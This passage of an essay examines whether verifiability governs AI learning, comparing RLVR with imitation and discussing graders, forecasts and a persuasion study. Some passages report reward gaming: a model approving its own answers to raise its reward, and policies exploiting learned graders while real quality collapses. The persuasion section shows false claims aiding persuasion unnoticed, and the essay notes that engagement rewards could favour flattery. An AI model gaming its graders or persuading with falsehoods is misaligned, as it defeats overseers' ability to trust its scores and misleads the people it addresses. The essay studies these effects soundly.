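| None of this training | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
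| Imitating the larger model | 81.9 | 83.6 | 31.8 |
| Reward from the smaller model | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |

Imitation improved the model's IFEval score about 78% as much as reward did, but it also made the model worse at mathematics, which neither method had trained it on. Dash and colleagues suggest that imitation trains a model to match one set of outputs and can overwrite what it has already learned, whereas reward lets it keep any behaviour that doesn't lower its score.

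Differences between the two experiments may explain why their results conflict. Cohere's model began at 74%, so many of its attempts would already have been at least partly right, and its reward training ran for 500 steps, compared with 60 in the diagnosis experiment. The answers it imitated also came from another model and could be wrong, while those in the diagnosis task were always right. Neither experiment used human demonstrations, so they can't show how much a grader adds to good human examples.

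The Cohere experiment supports the view that better graders lead to better results. In shorter runs, using the original model as the grader brought no improvement, while GPT-OSS-20B raised the IFEval score to 82.4% and GPT-OSS-120B raised it to 84.0%. When the model graded its own answers as it trained, so that the grader changed too, the score fell to 55.1%. The model could increase its reward by approving its answers more readily, without improving them.

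### New abilities or better use of old ones

Even where RLVR clearly raises scores, researchers disagree about whether it teaches models anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and measured pass@k, which counts the problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

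If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. The model is now more reliable but solves a narrower range of problems, so its average success on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45% while its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

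Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had dozens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than the version trained with RLVR. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

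With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The pattern in programming is also hard to attribute to luck, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

Imitation did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through RLVR, and a model may be able to learn by imitation what its teacher found through reward. The result therefore doesn't show that imitation is the better method in general.

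*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of this account of standard RLVR. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all get a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most require new ways of reasoning. But the paper argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can take a model beyond its original range. Setlur and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect models to solve new problems, not just old ones faster, as long as the training data and the length of solutions grow together.

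*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It compares several explanations by intervening on one reasoning model's base model as the base model works on hard competition problems. According to the subtitle, reinforcement learning contributes "a few decisions the base model would not make".

Small improvements can add up to what looks like a new ability when a task is long. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so 1,000 attempts would almost never include a success. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

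The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues make a good case that the RLVR of early 2025 mainly made the models they tested, which had at most 32 billion parameters, more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. They leave open whether much more training would change the result, and suggest that models may need better ways to explore or to interact with an environment. The models that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 are far more capable, so the 2025 experiments are weak evidence about how those models acquired their skills.

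### Turning human text into a reward

Some methods combine imitation with reward by having the model reason before it predicts human text. The text then serves as the answer key, so nobody has to write one or grade the reasoning.

The simplest version rewards correct guesses. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter model think before predicting the next token in solutions to competition mathematics problems. In one example, the text so far is "Electric force grows with charge", and the next word is "size". The model makes eight attempts at each prediction, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches the real text and 0 if it doesn't. Before training, the researchers filtered out tokens that were easy to predict without thinking.

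The original model got 20.4% of the hardest tokens right when it predicted directly, and the trained model got 23.8% right when it reasoned first. The training also helped on questions with an answer key. It raised the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 68.9% to 71.1%. On a separate set of questions with checkable answers, it raised the score from 51.2% to 56.3%, whereas ordinary next-word training on the same text lowered the score to 10.7%.

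Dong and colleagues trained only on mathematical text, where there is often a reason why a particular token comes next. Prose gives writers more freedom, and a reward for exact matches treats a good synonym as a complete failure. *RLP* (2025) describes a more gradual reward, which compares the model's predictions with and without a thought:

reward = ln p(next token, with the thought) − ln p(next token, without it)

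If a thought raises the probability of the real next token from 0.2 to 0.5, it gets a reward of 0.92. A thought that lowers the probability gets a negative reward. The method can use every token in ordinary text, as pretraining does with log loss.

### A reward for planning a chapter

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) applied the idea to fiction. A model received information about a novel, including a summary of the plot so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next one. It then reasoned about the story and wrote a detailed plan for the next chapter. A second copy of the model, kept fixed during training, measured how much the plan helped it predict the novel's actual next chapter.

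The measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss per token. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The improvement from a plan is

I = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

The plan's reward is 0 if the improvement is below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and the full 1 from 2% upwards. The table shows three invented plans for a chapter in which the heroine finds her brother's letters.

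| Plan | Average log loss | Perplexity | Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 2.5000 | 12.18 | | |
| She searches the attic and finds some old letters | 2.4850 | 12.00 | 1.49% | 0.9 |
| The chapter should be exciting | 2.4998 | 12.18 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Her brother comes home in disguise | 2.5100 | 12.30 | −1.01% | 0 |

The first plan's 1.49% improvement applies to every token, so over a chapter of 3,000 tokens it reduces the total log loss by 45. This makes the author's exact chapter about 35 billion billion times more probable. The vague plan gives no improvement because it would suit almost any chapter.

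Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in or after 2024, 22 of them for training. People who worked in creative writing compared chapters from different versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers estimated that these readers would prefer a chapter based on the trained model's plan to one written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to one based on the untrained model's plan 64.7% of the time. They would prefer it to a chapter from a model that had learned to imitate the chapters directly 90% of the time.

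That last comparison was a poor test of imitation because the imitating model had only about 1,000 chapters to learn from and often repeated itself. The earlier experiment in which GPT-4o imitated individual authors shows that fine-tuning on books can work much better. Each chapter comparison also rests on only 20 judgments.

Plans that earned a higher reward by improving the predictions more tended to lead to chapters that readers preferred, but the correlation was only 0.33. A later paper, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), used the same chapter-prediction task.

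### Can these methods pass the human text?

The third plan in the table shows the problem with using one human text as the standard. The brother's return in disguise might make a better chapter than the letters, but it gets no reward because the author wrote something else. A model can get the full reward without copying the author exactly, but it gets no extra reward for improving on the author's idea.

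The evidence from fiction is also far from showing that models trained this way write better than authors. In Gurung and Lapata's early trials, readers almost always preferred the real chapter to the model's, so the researchers dropped real chapters from the comparisons. A larger model would probably do better, but it would still be trained to predict what the author wrote.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) have one language model play two roles, a writer and a critic. The writer answers a question, and the critic sees that answer next to an expert's and has to identify the expert's or declare a tie. The writer earns a reward when the critic picks the wrong answer, and can earn a smaller one for a tie, so its answer doesn't have to match the expert's wording. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also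 describes a way to learn a reward from demonstrations.

The game used only demonstrations but nearly matched RLVR on a number puzzle. On mathematics problems, its accuracy was 8.2 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative without a checker. On poetry, its win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher than that of the alternatives. GPT-5 judged the poems, so the result doesn't measure how much human readers would like them.

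This game also gives a model no lasting reward for surpassing the expert. If the model's poems became clearly better than the expert's, the critic could learn that the better poem was usually the model's. The model would then lose its reward until its poems became harder to tell apart from the expert's.

A model can still outperform individual writers if it learns from many people with different strengths, as the experiments on chess and specialized knowledge showed. Reasoning learned from human text may also help a model with questions the text never answers, as the higher exam scores in the experiment by Dong and colleagues suggest. The researchers could see that improvement because the exams had an answer key, but someone has to compare a model's chapter with the author's to find out which is better.

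## Whether the claim holds only beyond human demonstrations

According to the restricted thesis, ease of checking determines how well AI learns only beyond the level that human demonstrations can teach. A reward built from human text does not increase when a model writes better than that text. To improve further, the model needs another way to find out which of its attempts are better, and then it should matter a great deal whether anyone can check the results. GPT-3's news articles would not be a counterexample to this thesis, because it does not cover skills that human demonstrations can teach.

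Defenders can narrow almost any claim enough to exclude its counterexamples, so the restricted thesis needs independent support. Some of that support comes from how Wei argued for his law.

### What Wei's two sentences commit him to

Wei forecasts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The forecast doesn't cover tasks that lack one of these properties, so it would still hold if AI also solved some tasks that are hard to verify.

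Only a solvable, easily checked task that AI never solves could refute the forecast, and nobody can observe that AI will never solve a task. But Wei also set a rough deadline in July 2025, when he wrote that he expected AI to solve any solvable problem with all five of his properties "in the next few years". Even then, a failure would count against the forecast only if the problem were known to be solvable. If no AI system improves on the best known packing of eleven hexagons, for example, the reason may be that no better packing exists.

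Wei also says that ease of training is proportional to verifiability. This claim compares tasks, so it covers hard-to-check ones too. Taken literally, it implies that nobody could train AI on a task with zero verifiability. But neither quantity has an agreed scale, so a fairer reading is that the more checkable of two tasks is easier to train, other things being equal. GPT-3 learned to write passable news before it could multiply two-digit numbers, which contradicts even this reading unless the two tasks differed greatly in other ways that affect training.

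Language models probably learned to write prose before they learned to multiply because their training text contained far more prose than worked multiplication. But if the amount of text can outweigh ease of checking to this degree, ease of checking is only one influence among several and can't predict the order of learning by itself.

Wei's reasons also support a weaker claim than the one he makes. He observes that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized", which is another one-way conditional, and adds that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to create an environment for reinforcement learning. Together, these premises show that checkable tasks suit reinforcement learning. To conclude that hard-to-check tasks are hard to train by any method, Wei would also need to show that no other method works well, and pretraining is a counterexample. The argument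 is much stronger if we limit the conclusion to reinforcement learning, and that conclusion is close to the restricted thesis.

### Four readings of the claim

The *unrestricted thesis* applies to all skills and all kinds of training. Its best evidence comes from Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), who argue in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that progress has concentrated in mathematics, code and formal proof, where a reliable checker exists and is easy to run. Where the only reward comes from human preferences or a model acting as judge, they write, the same models "plateau at fluent but unaccountable reasoning". That fits o1, which people preferred to GPT-4o for mathematics but not for personal writing. However, they are describing gains from reinforcement learning, so their evidence supports the restricted thesis equally well. The unrestricted thesis adds a claim about pretraining, and the evidence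 is against that claim.

Two reinforcement learning researchers, Silver and Sutton (2025), give the clearest defence of the *restricted thesis* in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that "imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human capabilities to a competent level", but think that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman intelligence on many important tasks. They point out that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs are by definition missing from existing human data. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

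It is hard to say where "beyond human demonstrations" begins. Two small chess models trained without a grader outplayed the people whose games they learned from, but a defender of the claim can reply that everything the models knew still came from those games. If the only way to find out what demonstrations can teach is to see what a model learns from them, no result could count against the claim.

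A fixed standard would make the thesis testable, and the best single pieces of human work seem a reasonable choice. A chess player rated 1000 sometimes makes a move as good as a much stronger player's, and a model can make such moves more consistently than any of the players it imitates. Under this standard, the thesis is that imitation can make a model more reliable than people, but surpassing the best human work requires a grader.

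The *broad reading* counts log loss as a grader. People already use terms like "verifier" loosely. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim applies the word to human judges, learned models and exact programs, and treats preference training as a special case of the same process as RLVR. If log loss counts too, pretraining is no longer an exception, and the principle that models learn whatever a grader scores covers every stage of training.

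If log loss counts as verification, the principle no longer separates one skill from another. Log loss scores every token in the training text the same way, whether it belongs to a poem or a multiplication table, so differences in checkability disappear. The remaining differences are how much text demonstrates a skill and how much the skill helps to predict that text. The principle then becomes a claim about the supply of text, which is probably true but isn't what Wei or Karpathy set out to explain. Calling log loss verification also stretches Kim's definition, since log loss doesn't score solutions that the model proposes.

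The *two-factor reading*, that a model can learn a skill from either plenty of demonstrations or a good grader, accounts for both GPT-3's news articles and the later mathematics. A more careful version is that a model needs at least one of the two, and often needs both. Examples alone didn't teach GPT-3 a general method of multiplying, and a model can't learn from a grader if all its attempts fail. The two factors also overlap. Sagtani and Garg could supply perfect demonstrations only because a program had the right answers, and reinforcement learning on language models starts from abilities that came from text.

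### Eight tasks, sorted two ways

The table sorts eight tasks by the supply of demonstrations and by ease of checking, and adds how models have done on each.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many demonstrations | Chess: small models reached a rating of about 1500 from game records alone. Routine programming: by December 2025, Karpathy couldn't remember when he had last corrected a coding agent. | Short news articles: GPT-3 passed with casual readers in 2020. French to English translation: GPT-3 scored above a trained system in 2020. |
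| Few demonstrations | Multiplying long numbers: GPT-3 failed with two digits, and GPT-5 got 97.8% right with up to 15. Proving the Riemann hypothesis: done with Claude in November 2026. | Translation into Maasai: largely unusable in 2025. Planning a mission to Mars: no plan has yet faced a real test. |

Models could write news articles and translate French years before they could multiply long numbers, which contradicts the unrestricted thesis that they would master the tasks on the left of the table first. The broad reading implies that the top row came first. That was true in 2020, but by 2026 the most impressive result in the table was a proof that nobody had demonstrated before. The two-factor reading fits best, because models have made great progress everywhere except in the bottom right of the table.

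However, both could be true, because the two-factor reading is about which skills a model acquires, while the restricted thesis is about how good it gets at them. Models might learn to write news from examples alone but still need a grader to write it better than the best journalists.

Eight hand-picked tasks can illustrate these readings but can't prove any of them, and some placements are debatable. For instance, the web contains many multiplication tables but far fewer long products with the working shown. Other tasks fit less neatly. Karpathy recalls that models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", although a program could have marked millions of such questions. He also mentions a newer puzzle, in which someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. Even the best models may recommend walking because the car wash is so close.

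Karpathy's explanation is that being able to grade a task doesn't improve models until a company uses the grader in training. He now attributes models' uneven abilities to "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care.'" In a post on X about the same talk, Karpathy (2026) wrote that revenue and market size determine which tasks the leading companies include in reinforcement learning, and that users struggle when their task is left out.

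This addition is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Outsiders seldom know what a company trained on, so they can explain any success by saying the company cared and any failure by saying it didn't. Karpathy himself called the account "still not 100%" satisfying.

### What the restriction implies for forecasts

If the restricted thesis and the two-factor reading are both roughly right, a forecaster has to consider both what people have written down and what a computer can check. A hospital has thousands of discharge letters, so a model could learn to write them even if doctors disagree about which are good. Experienced nurses leave almost no written record of how they calm frightened patients. Both skills are hard to check, but AI should learn to write the letters much sooner.

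Tasks with neither demonstrations nor graders should be the last that models learn, but there may be fewer of these than it seems. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, points out that more things count as verifiable if we include the necessary parts of larger tasks. Nobody has written up a successful crewed mission to Mars, but a program can check a trajectory, and engineers have documented many spacecraft. Kim similarly suggests that a model could divide a problem into parts and devise its own check for each. Some of the difficulty would remain, since a plan can fail even when each part passes its test.

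Skills without graders should also level off near the best human work. Training on people's preferences may raise that limit somewhat, because readers can recognize a better paragraph than they could write. But Silver and Sutton argue that such training creates another limit, since "the agent cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater". They suggest that a model that had learned to reason only from the thought of 300 years ago might explain a physical problem in Newton's terms, and experts of that time would have marked its answer correct.

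Reddy M and Karmakar calculate how much an imperfect grader costs. Suppose a model writes N drafts and a grader picks the one it scores highest. If real quality and the grader's scores both follow bell curves and are linked in the simplest way, then

average quality of the chosen draft = ρ × m(N)

Here ρ is the correlation between the scores and real quality, and m(N) is how far the best of N random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten drafts, m is 1.54, so selecting with a perfect grader raises quality by 1.54 standard deviations. A grader with a correlation of 0.5 raises it by only 0.77 and would need about 570 drafts to match what the perfect grader achieves with ten.

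In practice, a weak grader can reverse progress, whereas in this formula it only slows it. Reddy M and Karmakar selected short computer programs automatically, either by running them or by using a learned grader that looked only at surface features. When the programs were selected by running them, the average score rose from 0.08 to 0.83 out of 1 as the number of candidates grew to 2,048. With the learned grader, the real score peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, because the grader increasingly picked programs that merely looked right.

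The size of this effect depends on the task and the grader. In a richer set of programs, quality levelled off rather than collapsing. Some language models used as judges did much better than the formula predicts. With 32 candidates, they reached 74% of a perfect grader's result despite a correlation of only about 0.12. These are small experiments on code, so they support the general expectation of a plateau but can't show how high it would be for prose.

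Early fluency is weak evidence about later progress. In 2020, someone comparing GPT-3's journalism with its arithmetic might have expected AI to produce great novels before great mathematics. But GPT-3 learned journalism from human examples, which become less useful as a model approaches their level. Mathematics can be checked reliably, so training can keep rewarding better work however good a model becomes.

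The restriction also affects which errors remain. Editors and readers remove many of the mistakes they notice from published text, and preference training discourages those that the judges notice. Mistakes that nobody notices stay in the examples and don't lower the model's reward. So in skills without a good grader, a disproportionate share of the remaining errors should be ones that readers miss, like the wrong history in GPT-3's article about the Methodists.

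### Persuasion as a test of the ceiling

Persuasion is a good test of the predicted plateau because the internet is full of arguments, but it is hard to tell from a single conversation how persuasive someone is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. In three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

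The human persuaders included the top performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people, fundraisers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, in points relative to the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

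| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

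In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Fundraisers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater (0.0 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.7 to 1.6). Normally, the AI replied with 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. So although the AI normally performed better than the best people at a skill that is hard to check, this does not clearly refute the plateau.

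Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from making more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too.

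Judged by how persuasive they were with a given number of words, these models were about as good as the best people tested, as the restricted thesis predicts. The slow AI averaged 6.4 exchanges per conversation, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so each of its messages may have been slightly less effective than theirs. But tight length limits may also suit people better than models. The plateau matters little to anyone trying to win votes or donations, because a model that writes only as well as an expert can still get better results by writing five times as much.

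The experiment can't show which stage of training gave the models this skill. Hackenburg and colleagues used commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave them written instructions. Preference training may have unintentionally made such models more persuasive, since people tend to reward answers that convince them. Measurement also helped because the researchers instructed the models to provide plenty of information, a strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments.

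A developer could go further and reward a model for changing people's opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues are withholding most of their transcripts partly because people could use them, together with the recorded changes of opinion, to train persuasive models. Persuasion can therefore be scored, though the results are noisy and slow to collect. If training on such scores made a model more persuasive than the best human debaters with arguments of equal length, that would strongly support the restricted thesis.

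The study supports the prediction about unnoticed errors more directly. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot, so a grader based on listeners' impressions would have rewarded both.

But five to ten months later, AI's effect on listeners' opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people's from 7.3 to 0.4. A grader that measured opinions only at the end of the conversation would greatly overstate the lasting effect of both.

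### Whether gains spread to unchecked tasks

Skills without graders could get past the plateau if training on checkable tasks also improved them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says this is already happening. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he was very confident about tasks that people can verify. He said his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" concerned tasks they can't, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR gene editing, or writing a novel.

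His three examples differ in how easily they can be tested and whether humans have demonstrated them. Novels are hard to judge, but AI has many to imitate. Laboratory experiments can eventually show whether a gene-editing method works, although nobody could have demonstrated CRISPR before its discovery. A Mars mission has neither complete demonstrations nor quick tests. If the two-factor reading is right, AI should be able to write a competent novel long before it can plan a mission to Mars.

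Patel objected that so much emphasis on verification suggests the models don't generalize well, since people become good at many things that nobody can easily check. Amodei replied, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't," but gave no measurements. He also said he could be wrong if AI mastered everything verifiable and many of the gains spread, but not far enough to cover the rest.

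Amodei supported his view with an analogy to pretraining. GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow collection of literary text, didn't generalize well to other kinds of text, but GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web, did. He thinks reinforcement learning is on the same path, since it began with mathematics competitions and moved on to code and then to many other tasks. The analogy is reasonable, but GPT-2's training text contained examples of the skills it picked up, including translation and summarization. Even a broad set of checkable tasks may not include whatever makes a novel good.

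Most of the measured gains described earlier are on tasks with checkable answers. The rewards that Dash and colleagues and Dong and colleagues used also raised scores on tests the models hadn't trained for, but those tests had answer keys too. OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o is a closer test of hard-to-verify skills because people judged the answers, and it showed no gain in personal writing. However, it used an early version of o1, the first model of its kind, and newer ones have trained on a much wider range of tasks.

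A test can show that a program works, but not that another programmer would enjoy reading it. In April 2026, Karpathy said that models write code that works but is "gross", often bloated, repetitive and awkwardly organized. When he asked models to simplify microGPT, his minimal program for training a language model, they couldn't do it. He suspects that their training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one.

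This comparison is useful because a model that learns from a file of code sees both how the code works and how it is organized, so a shortage of examples can't easily explain why one improved faster. But the comparison is only one programmer's impression, and a lot of the human code online is bloated too. Karpathy sees no fundamental obstacle and thinks the companies "just haven't done it yet".

The commentary on Amodei's interview takes the middle position that developers need verification to train a model on a task, and that the model then often does well on other tasks, "albeit less well". To test this, expert readers would have to compare essays or advice from the same model before and after RLVR, without knowing which version wrote which. Such a test is slow and expensive, unlike an exam, so claims about gains in unchecked skills are hard to confirm.

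### How much of a model's ability comes from imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks people overestimate the role of reinforcement learning. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* and the discussion below it, he argues that a model gets far less information per hour of computing from reinforcement learning than from imitation.

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt ran to thousands of tokens. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the reward carries an average of 0.08 bits per attempt. By comparison, a single token in pretraining carries two bits if the model gave it a probability of 0.25.

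Byrnes contrasts language models with AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. He writes that in training runs of 72 hours, it went far past what people had worked out over centuries. Language models use imitation to absorb what people have worked out, "and then tweak it a bit at the end via RLVR". His evidence is that people can still mostly read the reasoning that models write. A teenager who became a research mathematician would eventually write notes that made no sense to her younger self, and RLVR hasn't changed models nearly that much.

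One reader replied that bits are a poor measure of importance. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up space in a model but hardly matters, while a general habit of good reasoning might need very little information and change everything the model does. Byrnes broadly agreed. Another reader doubted that readable reasoning reveals much, because human experts also reach insights in ways they can't describe and then explain them in familiar words.

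Byrnes also wrote that mathematicians with the right background can quickly understand results from language models, which suggests to him that the models are working within human ideas. The very long proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case, because it still lacked a complete readable explanation in late November. But a very long proof may consist mostly of familiar steps.

Byrnes's account leaves an important role for graders. When a reader asked why companies spend so much computing power on such an inefficient method, he answered that RLVR makes a small but very valuable change. A company can produce the same change more cheaply by having its model imitate one that already reasons well, "but you can't push the SOTA [state of the art] that way." Someone has to train the better model first. So although Byrnes gives imitation most of the credit and Silver and Sutton expect its role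 to shrink, all three agree that imitation alone can't take the best models further.

They disagree about how much graders could eventually achieve. Silver and Sutton want rewards based on consequences. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, but people who eat the cake can say whether they liked it. A health assistant could learn from its users' sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. In principle, these outcomes would provide a way to grade advice, one of the skills that most clearly lacks a grader.

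The British trial of advice from GPT-4o makes that look difficult, because its signals were slow and faint, and a model that needed thousands of them would hardly learn at all. Some of the quicker signals on Silver and Sutton's list, such as likes and sales, measure what attracts people and could reward flattery. Silver and Sutton suggest correcting for this with users' reports of their satisfaction, but flattery may also make users more satisfied.

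Reddy M and Karmakar propose a compromise in which a learned grader scores most of the work and is regularly corrected using real outcomes. In one of their training experiments, a model learned to get high scores from a fixed grader while the real quality of its programs fell by 90%. When they kept updating the grader with a small stream of real test results, quality stayed about six times as high as with the fixed one. However, these corrections could come much more slowly for career advice, which may take years to show results, than for programs, which take seconds.

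Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to see how far an AI system can get without any demonstrations. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announce that their firm, Sequoia, has invested in it, and describe a system that will learn only from the consequences of its own actions: "No pre-training. No imitation." They say it could rediscover language, science and mathematics. A proof checker could guide it in mathematics, but it is harder to see how it could learn to write English that people enjoy without reading what people have written or getting their reactions. Silver and Sutton's idea of experience allows for such reactions, since they note that a dog learns entirely from experience and that people are part of that experience.
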